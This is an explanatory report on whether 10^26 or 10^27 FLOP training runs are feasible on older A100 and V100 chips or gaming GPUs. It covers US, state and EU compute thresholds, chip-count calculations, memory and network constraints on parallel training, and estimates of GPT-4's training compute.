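# Whether a 10^26 FLOP training run is feasible on A100, V100 or consumer GPUs

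## The 10^26 threshold and how to turn it into a number of chips

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next piece of a text, comparing the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusting their internal numbers, over trillions of words. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, so the FLOP total is a reasonable measure of the size of a training run.

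Since 2023 lawmakers have used this total to decide which models need special oversight, most often setting the threshold at 10^26. Developers who train at that scale generally use tens of thousands of recent data-centre chips, mostly Nvidia's, and most plans for governing AI hardware concentrate on new chips of that class. But older data-centre chips, notably Nvidia's V100 (2017) and A100 (2020), are still running, and gaming cards do the same kind of arithmetic. Whether any of these could carry out a run of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP depends partly on how many chips it would take, which is a simple division, and partly on engineering problems that the division leaves out.

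### The thresholds in law

The 10^26 FLOP threshold entered American policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. A few months later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that developers had to tell the US government about any general-purpose system trained with 10^26 FLOP and show how they had tested it. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that no model on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP at that point, and it finds no strong technical basis for the number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first model to pass the threshold, xAI's Grok 3, came out a month later.

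The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, later put the same figure into statute. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages. The definition counts low- and high-precision operations equally, so a chip that runs faster on 8-bit numbers reaches the threshold sooner.

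SB 53 applies from the moment someone starts training a model that they intend to take past 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small group that managed to train such a model on second-hand cards would still have to publish a transparency report before releasing it and report serious incidents.

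SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and other states have copied it. New York's RAISE Act originally had a floor of $100 million in compute cost and covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). An Illinois law with the same threshold takes effect that day, though many of its duties begin in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). A bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, also uses 10^26 and would override state AI laws for three years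 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The European Union set a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer can show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission may change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

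American opinion has also begun to move towards the lower threshold of 10^25. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill that used it. Sacks said that Anthropic had written the bill and that it would eventually catch start-ups far from the frontier, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Then on December 4 Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, and that the models below that line included some that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

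In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN pointed out that the disclosed figure includes post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that the word "most" means the company's largest models could have used more.

In 2023, a run of 10^26 FLOP was larger than the training run of any model on the market. By the end of 2026, a developer with methods as good as Anthropic's could build a model near the frontier with less compute than that, so a fleet of old chips that fell short of 10^26 by a factor of two or three might still matter a good deal. But those methods are not public, and a developer without them would need more compute for the same result.

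### From a model to a number of operations

A language model consists of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers estimate the training compute of such a model with a short rule:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model reads in training. The six is the number of FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes two FLOP because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which finds how the error depends on each parameter, takes four because it needs two calculations of the same size as the forward pass. One finds the correction for a layer's parameters, and the other finds the error signal to pass to the layer before it.

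A model with one trillion parameters therefore reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens, and a model half that size after about 33 trillion. The rule does not predict which model would be better.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out the computation a model uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows as passages get longer. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should count only those active parameters. Reinforcement learning needs separate accounting because the model also generates text, at roughly two FLOP per parameter per token, before it learns from any of it. For a large model's main training run, the errors are small compared with the uncertainty about the chips' actual speed.

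### Peak speed, number formats and utilisation

Chip makers quote speed in FLOP/s, operations per second, and for modern chips in TFLOP/s, trillions per second. These figures can overstate the speed available for training. Clark's example is the H100, the data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, whose datasheet lists 3,958 TFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparse matrices, in which half of the entries are zeros that the chip can skip. Ordinary training does not use sparse matrices, so the real ceiling is 1,979 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and about 990 with 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure is the H100's dense (non-sparse) peak, the fairest measure for comparing old and new chips.

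The number of bits is how much memory each number takes up. Fewer bits mean more operations per second and less data to move, but more rounding error. Most large training runs have used one of two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. BF16 rounds more coarsely but covers a much wider range of magnitudes, so very small corrections do not round to zero. The V100 handles only FP16 at full speed, so developers who train on it must rescale values to keep them in range. The A100 added support for BF16. The H100 and the two latest generations of gaming cards also have hardware for an 8-bit format, FP8, which the V100 and A100 lack.

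Nvidia limits its gaming cards to half speed when they keep the running sums of a matrix multiplication in 32-bit precision, as they should in training. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes this limit for the RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second for that card, a figure that assumes 4-bit arithmetic and includes the doubling for sparse matrices. For dense 16-bit matrices with 32-bit sums, the figure is 209.5 trillion, one sixteenth as much.

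No chip sustains its dense peak throughout a training run, because its arithmetic units wait for data from memory and results from other chips, and some of the work is bookkeeping. Utilisation, or MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), is the share of the peak that goes into useful training work. It doesn't count the recalculation of intermediate results that were discarded to save memory. According to Clark, Google reported an MFU of about 46% for PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. A common planning figure for a well-run cluster is 40%.

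Utilisation percentages can mislead when a run mixes number formats. Luo and colleagues trained on RTX 5090s with most of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and their cards averaged 192 TFLOP/s in the larger phase of the run. That is 92% of the 16-bit peak, but 59% of a peak weighted for the formats they used, which is about 327 TFLOP/s. Where a measured speed in TFLOP/s exists, it is a better input to the chip calculation than a percentage.

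### Splitting one model across many chips

A single A100 at 40% utilisation would need about 25,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Engineers always divide training at this scale among many chips, using three methods.

Data parallelism runs several replicas of the model, each on its own chip or group of chips. Each replica processes a different share of the data and computes an update to the parameters. The chips then average these updates and apply the result to every replica, so the replicas stay identical. This exchange happens only once per step, but it involves a large amount of data, proportional to the number of parameters.

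Pipeline parallelism splits a replica by layers. The first chip holds the first few layers and passes its results to a second chip, which holds the next few, and so on. Little data moves between these stages, but the last chip sits idle until the first results arrive. Engineers reduce idle time by splitting the data into small batches that follow one another through the pipeline. With p stages and m small batches, a pass takes m + p − 1 time slots, and each chip works in only m of them. With 8 stages and 32 batches, each chip is idle for 7 of 39 slots, or 18% of the time.

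Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer. Each chip multiplies by its own slice of the layer's matrices, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. They do this several times per layer across the forward and backward passes. This spreads a very large layer over many chips with small memories, but it works well only when the links between them are very fast.

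The links that carry this traffic are called the interconnect. Inside a server, data-centre chips communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection. Gaming cards since the RTX 4090 have no NVLink and depend on PCIe, the general-purpose slot a card plugs into. Training clusters usually connect their servers with a network such as InfiniBand, which is slower still. In Luo and colleagues' cluster, eight cards share one InfiniBand connection of 100 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, or about 12 per card. An A100 can exchange 600 gigabytes per second with the other chips in its server over NVLink.

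Large runs combine the methods, usually with tensor parallelism within a server, pipeline stages across a few servers, and data parallelism across the whole cluster. Luo and colleagues left out tensor parallelism because their links were too slow for it, and ran 96 cards as 24 replicas, each a pipeline of four.

### Six chips compared

The table below uses Nvidia's published specifications to compare the legacy chips and gaming cards with the H100. Speeds are peak rates for dense operations that accumulate in 32-bit precision. Link speeds are for connections within a server and add both directions together.

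| Chip | Year | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory | Power | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | none | 16 or 32 GB | 300 W | NVLink, 300 GB/s |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | none | 40 or 80 GB | 400 W | NVLink, 600 GB/s |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 71 | none | 24 GB | 350 W | PCIe, 64 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 165 | 330 | 24 GB | 450 W | PCIe, 64 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 209.5 | 419 | 32 GB | 575 W | PCIe, 128 GB/s |
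| H100 | 2022 | 989.5 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 700 W | NVLink, 900 GB/s |

The RTX 3090 can also connect to one other card over a short NVLink bridge, at about 112 GB/s. The PCIe speeds in the table are theoretical. As sold, gaming cards must pass data to each other through the server's main memory, which makes the actual speeds much lower.

Gaming cards do fairly well on arithmetic but fall behind on memory and links. An RTX 5090 has two thirds of an A100's 16-bit speed, and it can work in 8-bit, which an A100 cannot. Analysts often express mixed fleets in H100-equivalents, the amount of hardware that matches one H100 in 16-bit speed. On that scale, an A100 is worth 0.32 of an H100, an RTX 5090 0.21, an RTX 4090 0.17, a V100 0.13 and an RTX 3090 0.07. The scale ignores memory and links, so it overrates gaming cards.

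### The number of chips

Suppose a chip has a peak speed of P operations per second and a utilisation of U. In each second it does P × U useful operations, and over a run of T seconds it does P × U × T. A fleet does that many times the number of chips. Setting the fleet's total equal to the training compute C and rearranging gives:

number of chips = C / (P × U × T)

A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. To finish 10^26 operations in that time, a fleet must sustain 1.157 × 10^19 useful FLOP/s, or about 11.6 million TFLOP/s. An A100 at 40% utilisation contributes 124.8 TFLOP/s, so the run needs about 93,000 of them. An H100 at the same utilisation contributes 396 TFLOP/s, so the run needs about 29,000.

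For two of the older or cheaper chips, we can use speeds from real training runs. The V100s that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, averaged about 24.6 TFLOP/s each, a fifth of their peak. For the RTX 5090, we use the 192 TFLOP/s from Luo and colleagues. The next table compares results at these speeds with results under the 40% assumption.

| Chip | Useful speed per chip (TFLOP/s) | Basis | Chips for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | Chips for 10^27 FLOP in 100 days |
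|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 24.6 | measured, GPT-3 | 470,000 | 4.7 million |
| V100 | 50 | 40% of 16-bit peak | 231,000 | 2.3 million |
| A100 | 124.8 | 40% of 16-bit peak | 93,000 | 930,000 |
| RTX 3090 | 28.4 | 40% of 16-bit peak | 408,000 | 4.1 million |
| RTX 4090 | 66.1 | 40% of 16-bit peak | 175,000 | 1.75 million |
| RTX 5090 | 192 | measured, mostly 8-bit | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 83.8 | 40% of 16-bit peak | 138,000 | 1.4 million |
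| H100 | 395.8 | 40% of 16-bit peak | 29,000 | 290,000 |

For the EU's line of 10^25 the counts shrink to a tenth: about 9,300 A100s, 6,000 RTX 5090s or 47,000 V100s.

The paired rows show that the choice of number format and speed estimate changes the results by a factor of two or more. Clark's calculation assumes 60% utilisation for A100s, based on anecdotal evidence, and arrives at about 150 million chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP, or 62,000 chips for 100 days. For H100s working in 8-bit at 40% utilisation, it gives 34.7 million chip-hours, or about 14,500 chips for the same period. That is half the number in the table, because 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed. Developers can't use this faster format on A100s, which matters when comparing legacy chips with a modern fleet.

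Older chips would also use more electricity. At rated power, the 93,000 A100s would draw 37 megawatts and the 29,000 H100s about 20. The V100s needed at the speed measured for GPT-3 would draw 141 megawatts. These figures exclude cooling, CPUs and network equipment.

### How run length and utilisation change the count

The thresholds don't require a run to finish in 100 days. A developer with half as many chips can reach the same total by training for twice as long. The table shows this trade-off for A100s and a total of 10^26 FLOP.

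| Utilisation | 30 days | 100 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 618,000 | 185,000 | 103,000 | 51,000 |
| 30% | 412,000 | 124,000 | 69,000 | 34,000 |
| 40% | 309,000 | 93,000 | 52,000 | 25,000 |
| 60% | 206,000 | 62,000 | 34,000 | 17,000 |

A developer with 25,000 A100s could therefore reach the threshold in a year, if utilisation held at 40% throughout. Algorithms improve quickly, however, and a model that takes a year to train will use methods that are a year old when it is finished. The developer might do better to start later with faster chips or better methods, though one who cannot get newer chips has less reason to wait.

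The table also counts only days of actual training. Chips fail, software has bugs, and runs sometimes have to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Clark multiplies the cost by 1.5 to allow for these problems. In the basic case, the same factor gives 139,000 A100s for 100 days, or the original 93,000 for 150 days.

### The assumption that the fleet works as one machine

The formula assumes that every chip adds the same throughput, so it gives the same answer for 93,000 A100s in one building as for 93,000 spread across a hundred. In ordinary training, the replicas have to combine their updates at every step, and the slowest chip or link holds up all the others. Larger fleets also spend a greater share of each step on communication. Luo and colleagues saw this even in a small cluster, where average throughput per card fell 19%, from 238 TFLOP/s with 24 cards to 192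 with 96. The estimate of 60,000 RTX 5090s applies the 96-card speed to a fleet more than 600 times as large, training a far larger model, so it is better read as a lower bound on the number of cards needed than as a forecast.

The number of useful replicas is also limited. With more replicas, the model processes more data before each update. Up to a point, this makes each update more accurate, so the run needs fewer steps. Past that point, more data adds little accuracy, and the extra chips use FLOP without shortening training much. Those FLOP still count towards a legal threshold, so a developer with an inefficient fleet could pass 10^26 and have a worse model than that much compute would normally produce.

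Reinforcement learning depends less on fast connections between chips, because much of its compute goes into having the model write answers, which separate groups of chips can do with little communication. SB 53 counts this compute in full, so part of a 10^26 total could come from hardware that would be useless for the main run. Each group still needs enough memory to hold a copy of the model. A trillion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so a group would need 63 RTX 5090s just to store it, plus more memory for the calculation itself.

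## What a 10^26 FLOP model needs in memory and network speed

A developer can use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model on relatively little text or a smaller one on much more. The usual guide to this balance is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper. It reports training more than 400 language models and finds that developers get the best result from a fixed amount of compute by increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. The resulting ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that this ratio stays nearly constant as models grow, because extra parameters and extra tokens reduce a model's errors at almost the same rate.

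With D = 20N, the rule C = 6ND becomes C = 120N². A 10^26 FLOP run therefore produces a model with 0.91 trillion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens. A 10^27 FLOP run produces a model only about three times as large, with 2.9 trillion parameters trained on 58 trillion tokens. The smaller model is a convenient example because 10^26 FLOP is the figure in the laws.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

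Storing the finished model takes two bytes per parameter, but training it takes about 16. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) breaks down this total for Adam, the standard training algorithm, which sets the size of each correction from running averages of earlier ones.

| Item | Bytes per parameter | Total for the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 1.8 TB | The parameters as the chips use them in calculation |
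| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 1.8 TB | How the error depends on each parameter |
| Weights, 32-bit | 4 | 3.7 TB | A precise copy, so that rounding does not erase small corrections |
| Momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 3.7 TB | Running average of the gradients |
| Variance, 32-bit | 4 | 3.7 TB | Running average of their squares |

Together these come to 14.6 TB. That would fill about 180 A100s of 80 GB, 460 cards of 32 GB, 610 cards of 24 GB or 910 V100s of 16 GB. In practice a replica needs more. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) counts 20 bytes per parameter because it includes a second, 32-bit copy of the gradients. It gives the minimum for a trillion-parameter model as 320 A100s or 800 V100s of 32 GB, about 26 TB either way.

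A fleet large enough to do the arithmetic has plenty of memory in total, so 93,000 A100s could hold about 500 replicas of the model. The harder problem is that a single layer is too big for a single chip. Suppose the example model has a width of 25,600, the number of values that represent each token. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes running a trillion-parameter model of that width on A100s. The number of parameters in a layer is about 12 times the square of the width, or 7.9 billion, so the example has 116 layers. At 16 bytes per parameter, one layer takes up 126 GB.

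Training also needs room for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses again. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, give the number of bytes per layer as:

sbh × (34 + 5as/h)

Here s is the length of a passage in tokens, b the number of passages in each small batch, h the width and a the number of attention heads, the units that compare tokens. For one passage of 2,048 tokens and 160 heads, this comes to 5.1 GB per layer. The first chips in a pipeline start new passages before the earlier ones come back, so they store as much as one passage produces in all 116 layers. If eight A100s split each layer, that is 75 GB per chip, nearly all of its memory.

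### Sharding, recomputation and host memory

In ordinary data parallelism, every replica stores all 16 bytes per parameter, although the training run needs only one copy of Adam's optimizer state. Sharding that state across the replicas cuts memory to about four bytes per parameter, and sharding the gradients as well cuts it to about two. Neither step adds network traffic. If each group of eight A100s holds two layers, sharding the optimizer state alone reduces the memory used on each GPU from 31 GB to 8 GB.

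Developers can also shard the weights, so that doubling the number of chips halves the memory each one needs for the model. With full sharding, 1,024 chips can hold a trillion-parameter model in less than 16 GB each. But every chip then has to fetch each layer's weights just before using them, which raises traffic by half and works badly in large fleets. Narayanan and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model this way on 384 to 1,536 A100s, keeping the batch size the same. The speed fell from 144 to 44 TFLOP/s per chip, and going from 768 to 1,536 chips saved no time. With tensor and pipeline parallelism, the speed fell only from 153 to 141 TFLOP/s per chip.

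Recomputation means discarding activations and calculating them again during the backward pass. In the example, full recomputation reduces them from 75 GB to 12 GB per chip but lengthens training by 30–40%. Korthikanti and colleagues found a faster method, which discards only the results of comparing tokens, because these take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recalculate. In the example, this leaves 26 GB per chip. It adds about 2% to the training time of a trillion-parameter model, and the group reached 56% utilisation with a model of that size on 512 A100s.

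An A100 has more than enough memory for the method that takes less computation. A 32 GB card could barely fit it if eight cards shared each layer. A 24 GB card would need full recomputation, and even with that, a 16 GB V100's memory would be almost full.

A third option is to keep most of the data in the server's ordinary RAM (host memory) or on its solid-state drives, and move each piece to the chip when it is needed. Rajbhandari and colleagues fitted a 32-trillion-parameter model onto 512 V100s this way in 2021, and reached 40% of peak speed with smaller models. So a small fleet can hold a very large model, but 512 V100s at 40% of peak speed would take 127 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

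How much the use of host memory slows training depends on how fast data gets to the chip. In those V100 servers, one chip could read at 12 GB per second, but only at 3 when all 16 were reading. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with ROUNDPIPE* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that on an RTX 4090, recalculating a layer's activations was 2.4 to 5.8 times faster than fetching them from host memory. The paper's system keeps the weights in host memory and lets any card work on any part of the model. On eight RTX 4090s, it ran at 76% or more of the speed of existing systems on eight A800s, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market. The tests fine-tuned models inside a single server, so they are weak evidence of how the system would perform across thousands of servers.

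### Traffic between replicas

After each step, the replicas average their gradients. The example model's gradients take up 1.8 TB in 16-bit precision, and sending them once over a 100 Mbit/s internet connection would take about 40 hours. The standard method moves 3.6 TB, half to combine the gradients and half to distribute the result, and full sharding moves 5.4 TB.

The number of exchanges depends on the batch size, which is the number of tokens the fleet processes between updates. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) assumes that the largest useful batch grows with the sixth root of training compute, which gives about 11 million tokens at 10^26 FLOP. The example would then take 1.65 million steps, or one every 5.2 seconds in a 100-day run. At 40 hours each, the exchanges alone would take about 7,700 years. Developers who train over the internet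 therefore use low-communication methods, which exchange updates much less often.

In a data centre the same traffic is manageable, because each chip exchanges gradients only for its own part of the model. If each group of eight chips holds two layers, each chip sends and receives 7.9 GB per step. Narayanan and colleagues' servers had 200 Gbit/s of InfiniBand per chip, or 25 GB per second each way. At that speed the exchange would take about 0.3 seconds, and much of it can happen during the backward pass.

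### Which link can carry which kind of parallelism

Data parallelism puts the least load on the links. The table below shows how long each kind of exchange would take in the example model if eight chips share each layer and process one 2,048-token passage at a time.

| Link | Speed per chip, each way | Tensor parallelism, per layer | Pipeline, per hand-over | Gradients, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
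| NVLink (A100) | 300 GB/s | 2 ms | 0.3 ms | 0.03 s |
| PCIe (RTX 5090), in theory | 64 GB/s | 11 ms | 2 ms | 0.1 s |
| PCIe (RTX 4090), in theory | 32 GB/s | 23 ms | 3 ms | 0.2 s |
| InfiniBand, 200 Gbit/s per chip | 25 GB/s | 29 ms | 4 ms | 0.3 s |
| InfiniBand shared by eight RTX 5090s | 6 GB/s | 117 ms | 17 ms | 1.3 s |
| Home internet, 100 Mbit/s | 0.0125 GB/s | 59 s | 8 s | 10 min |

An A100 at 40% utilisation needs about 97 ms for its share of the arithmetic in one layer, and an RTX 5090 at its measured speed needs about 63 ms. Tensor parallelism over NVLink therefore adds about 2% to an A100's time. Over InfiniBand it would add 30%, and over the slower connection that eight RTX 5090s share it would almost triple the time per layer. These delays are hard to hide because the next calculation has to wait for the result. In an early test, Rajbhandari and colleagues spread the layers of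 a 40-billion-parameter model across two V100 servers, and the chips ran at less than 5% of their peak.

PCIe is borderline. Its theoretical speed could carry the traffic from tensor parallelism for a model this wide, but real speeds between gaming cards are much lower. Width helps because a layer's arithmetic grows with the square of the width, while its traffic grows only in proportion to the width.

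Narayanan and colleagues combined all three methods to train a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s. They ran six replicas, each split into 64 pipeline stages of eight chips. The chips reached 52% of peak counting recomputed work and about 39% without it, and the lower figure is close to the one usually used for planning. The team estimated that training on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days. That run would use 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fortieth of the legal threshold.

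### Why the batch limits the size of the fleet

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 30 times as many A100s as that test, but its batch can't grow 30-fold without waste, because larger samples of text bring diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite an approximate formula for the improvement from one step:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + B_noise / B)

B is the batch size and B_noise is a constant that measures how much the samples vary. When B equals B_noise, a step achieves half of the possible improvement. A batch ten times larger uses ten times as much compute but achieves 91% of it, only 1.8 times as much progress.

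If the batch size stays fixed, each chip has less work per step as the number of chips grows. In Narayanan and colleagues' test, each pipeline had 512 passages to process per step, enough to keep idle time at about 11%, and their schedule reduced it further. In the example, 93,000 A100s would form about 200 replicas with 58 pipeline stages each. A batch of 11 million tokens contains about 5,400 passages, or 27 per pipeline, so with a simple schedule the chips would be idle 68% of the time.

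Better schedules can remove most of this idle time. One fills the gaps by postponing part of the backward pass. It needs just under twice as many small batches as there are stages, or 115 in this case, and cutting the passages into pieces of 400 tokens would provide about 138. Smaller pieces would be less efficient, because a chip has to read its weights from memory for each one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that an A100 server becomes inefficient below about 400 tokens.

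Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated these constraints together to find the largest three-month run in which chips still reach at least 80% of the utilisation that a single chip can sustain. For dense models, the limit was 3 × 10^27 FLOP on V100s, 3 × 10^28 on A100s and 2 × 10^28 on H100s. The H100's limit is lower than the A100's because Nvidia increased its arithmetic speed more than the speed of its links. A 10^26 FLOP run is therefore well within the limit for both V100s and A100s. A 10^27 FLOP run on V100s is close to the simulated limit, and a simpler calculation in the same paper puts the V100 limit at 10^27 FLOP.

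These results assume NVLink within servers, InfiniBand between them, ample memory and chips that never fail. The biggest uncertainty is the useful batch size. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that if it grows as fast as Zhang and colleagues found in 2024, the H100 limit rises from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

Slower links sharply lower the limit. To stay efficient, a server must spend at least as long calculating with its slice of a layer as exchanging the results. At half the link speed, the slice must be twice as wide and twice as tall, so only a quarter as many servers can share a given model. In a fixed time, they can finish training a model only a quarter as large. Since compute grows with the square of the model's size, the largest efficient run shrinks by a factor of 16. Links ten times slower would reduce the A100 limit from 3 × 10^28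 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The same formula gives a rough answer for gaming cards. In the cluster of RTX 5090s that trained Puro-2B, eight cards share one InfiniBand connection, and Nvidia rates each card's memory at 1.8 TB per second. If the eight cards could exchange data as freely as the parts of a single chip, the limit would be about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. If being in the same server gave them no advantage, it would be about 10^25. The cards are connected by PCIe, so the real figure is somewhere between the two. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the formula accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, so it can't establish whether such cards could do a 10^26 run efficiently in three months. A 10^27 run would exceed even the higher estimate.

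### Smaller models and mixtures of experts

Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the 20-to-1 ratio suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). At a more moderate 200 tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP produces a model with 0.29 trillion parameters. It needs 4.6 TB of memory, which fits on 58 A100s or about 145 cards of 32 GB. Its prediction error would be about 3% higher than at the 20-to-1 ratio, according to a formula in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), though the formula comes from experiments with much smaller models.

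The smaller model doesn't reduce the total traffic between replicas. Each gradient exchange shrinks to 0.58 TB, but with the same batch size the run takes about three times as many steps. Sending one 16-bit set of gradients per step adds up to 2C/(6B) bytes over the run, where B is the batch size in tokens, and this total doesn't depend on model size. A smaller model is also harder to spread over a large fleet, because its layers contain less arithmetic to divide and each step has to finish in 1.7 seconds instead of 5.2.

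A mixture of experts needs more memory than a dense model for the same compute. Suppose each layer has eight experts and each token uses one of them. Still assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all the experts, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model with 2.6 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 0.32 trillion. One replica then needs 41 TB, the memory of about 520 A100s or 1,300 cards of 32 GB, and a set of gradients grows to 5.2 TB.

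Chips that hold different experts must also pass tokens to one another. This takes little bandwidth when each token uses one expert but much more when it uses several. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, mixtures of experts raised the A100 limit to 2 × 10^29 FLOP and lowered the V100 limit slightly, to 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The simulation assumed that tokens spread evenly over the experts and that more experts allow a larger batch.

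### Absolute limits and costs in efficiency

Too little memory on each chip makes a run slower or more complicated, but does not rule it out if the servers have enough memory in total. Limited bandwidth has a similar effect. Once data movement becomes the bottleneck, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. A fleet ten times larger than the efficient size would still run at about half its normal utilisation, so a developer with enough cheap chips and electricity could accept the loss.

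Adding chips does not shorten delay, because the layers have to run in order, and so do the steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow nine microseconds for each matrix multiplication and the exchange that follows it, which adds up to about 4 milliseconds per step in the example. The schedule allows 5.2 seconds per step, so delay inside a data centre hardly matters at 10^26 FLOP. In their analysis, delay makes a three-month run impossible only at around 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

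A typical delay between machines in different cities might be 50 milliseconds. If chips that far apart shared the layers of the example model, each step would take at least 23 seconds. The run would last at least 15 months, even with unlimited bandwidth and any number of machines.

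## GPT-4: the largest known training run on A100s

In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, the limit for efficient training on A100s is about 300 times 10^26 FLOP. The largest known A100 run was far smaller. It produced GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 and released in March 2023, and took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about a fifth of the American legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP and twice the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

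### What OpenAI has disclosed and what others estimate

OpenAI has not confirmed that figure. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety, so any specific details about these come from outsiders.

The most detailed account is Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), published by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. They wrote that they had gathered information from many sources. Only paying subscribers could see the figures, but they leaked within a day. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, 13 trillion training tokens and a training cost of about $63 million. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online copy of SemiAnalysis's text, OpenAI used about 25,000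 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% of peak speed, and lost a good deal of time to failures.

A year later, in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) of SemiAnalysis put the cluster at about 20,000 A100s but kept the same run length and a total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI's database *Compute-intensive models* lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, trained on 25,000 40 GB A100s. Epoch labels the entry "Speculative" and gives a 90% confidence interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch relies on SemiAnalysis for the amount of training text, so its estimate is not independent of SemiAnalysis's.

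### Checking the figures against each other

According to the leaked details, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. Every token uses two experts plus about 55 billion shared parameters, so the model has 1.83 trillion parameters in total and 277 billion active ones. With the active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, C = 6ND gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to both published totals.

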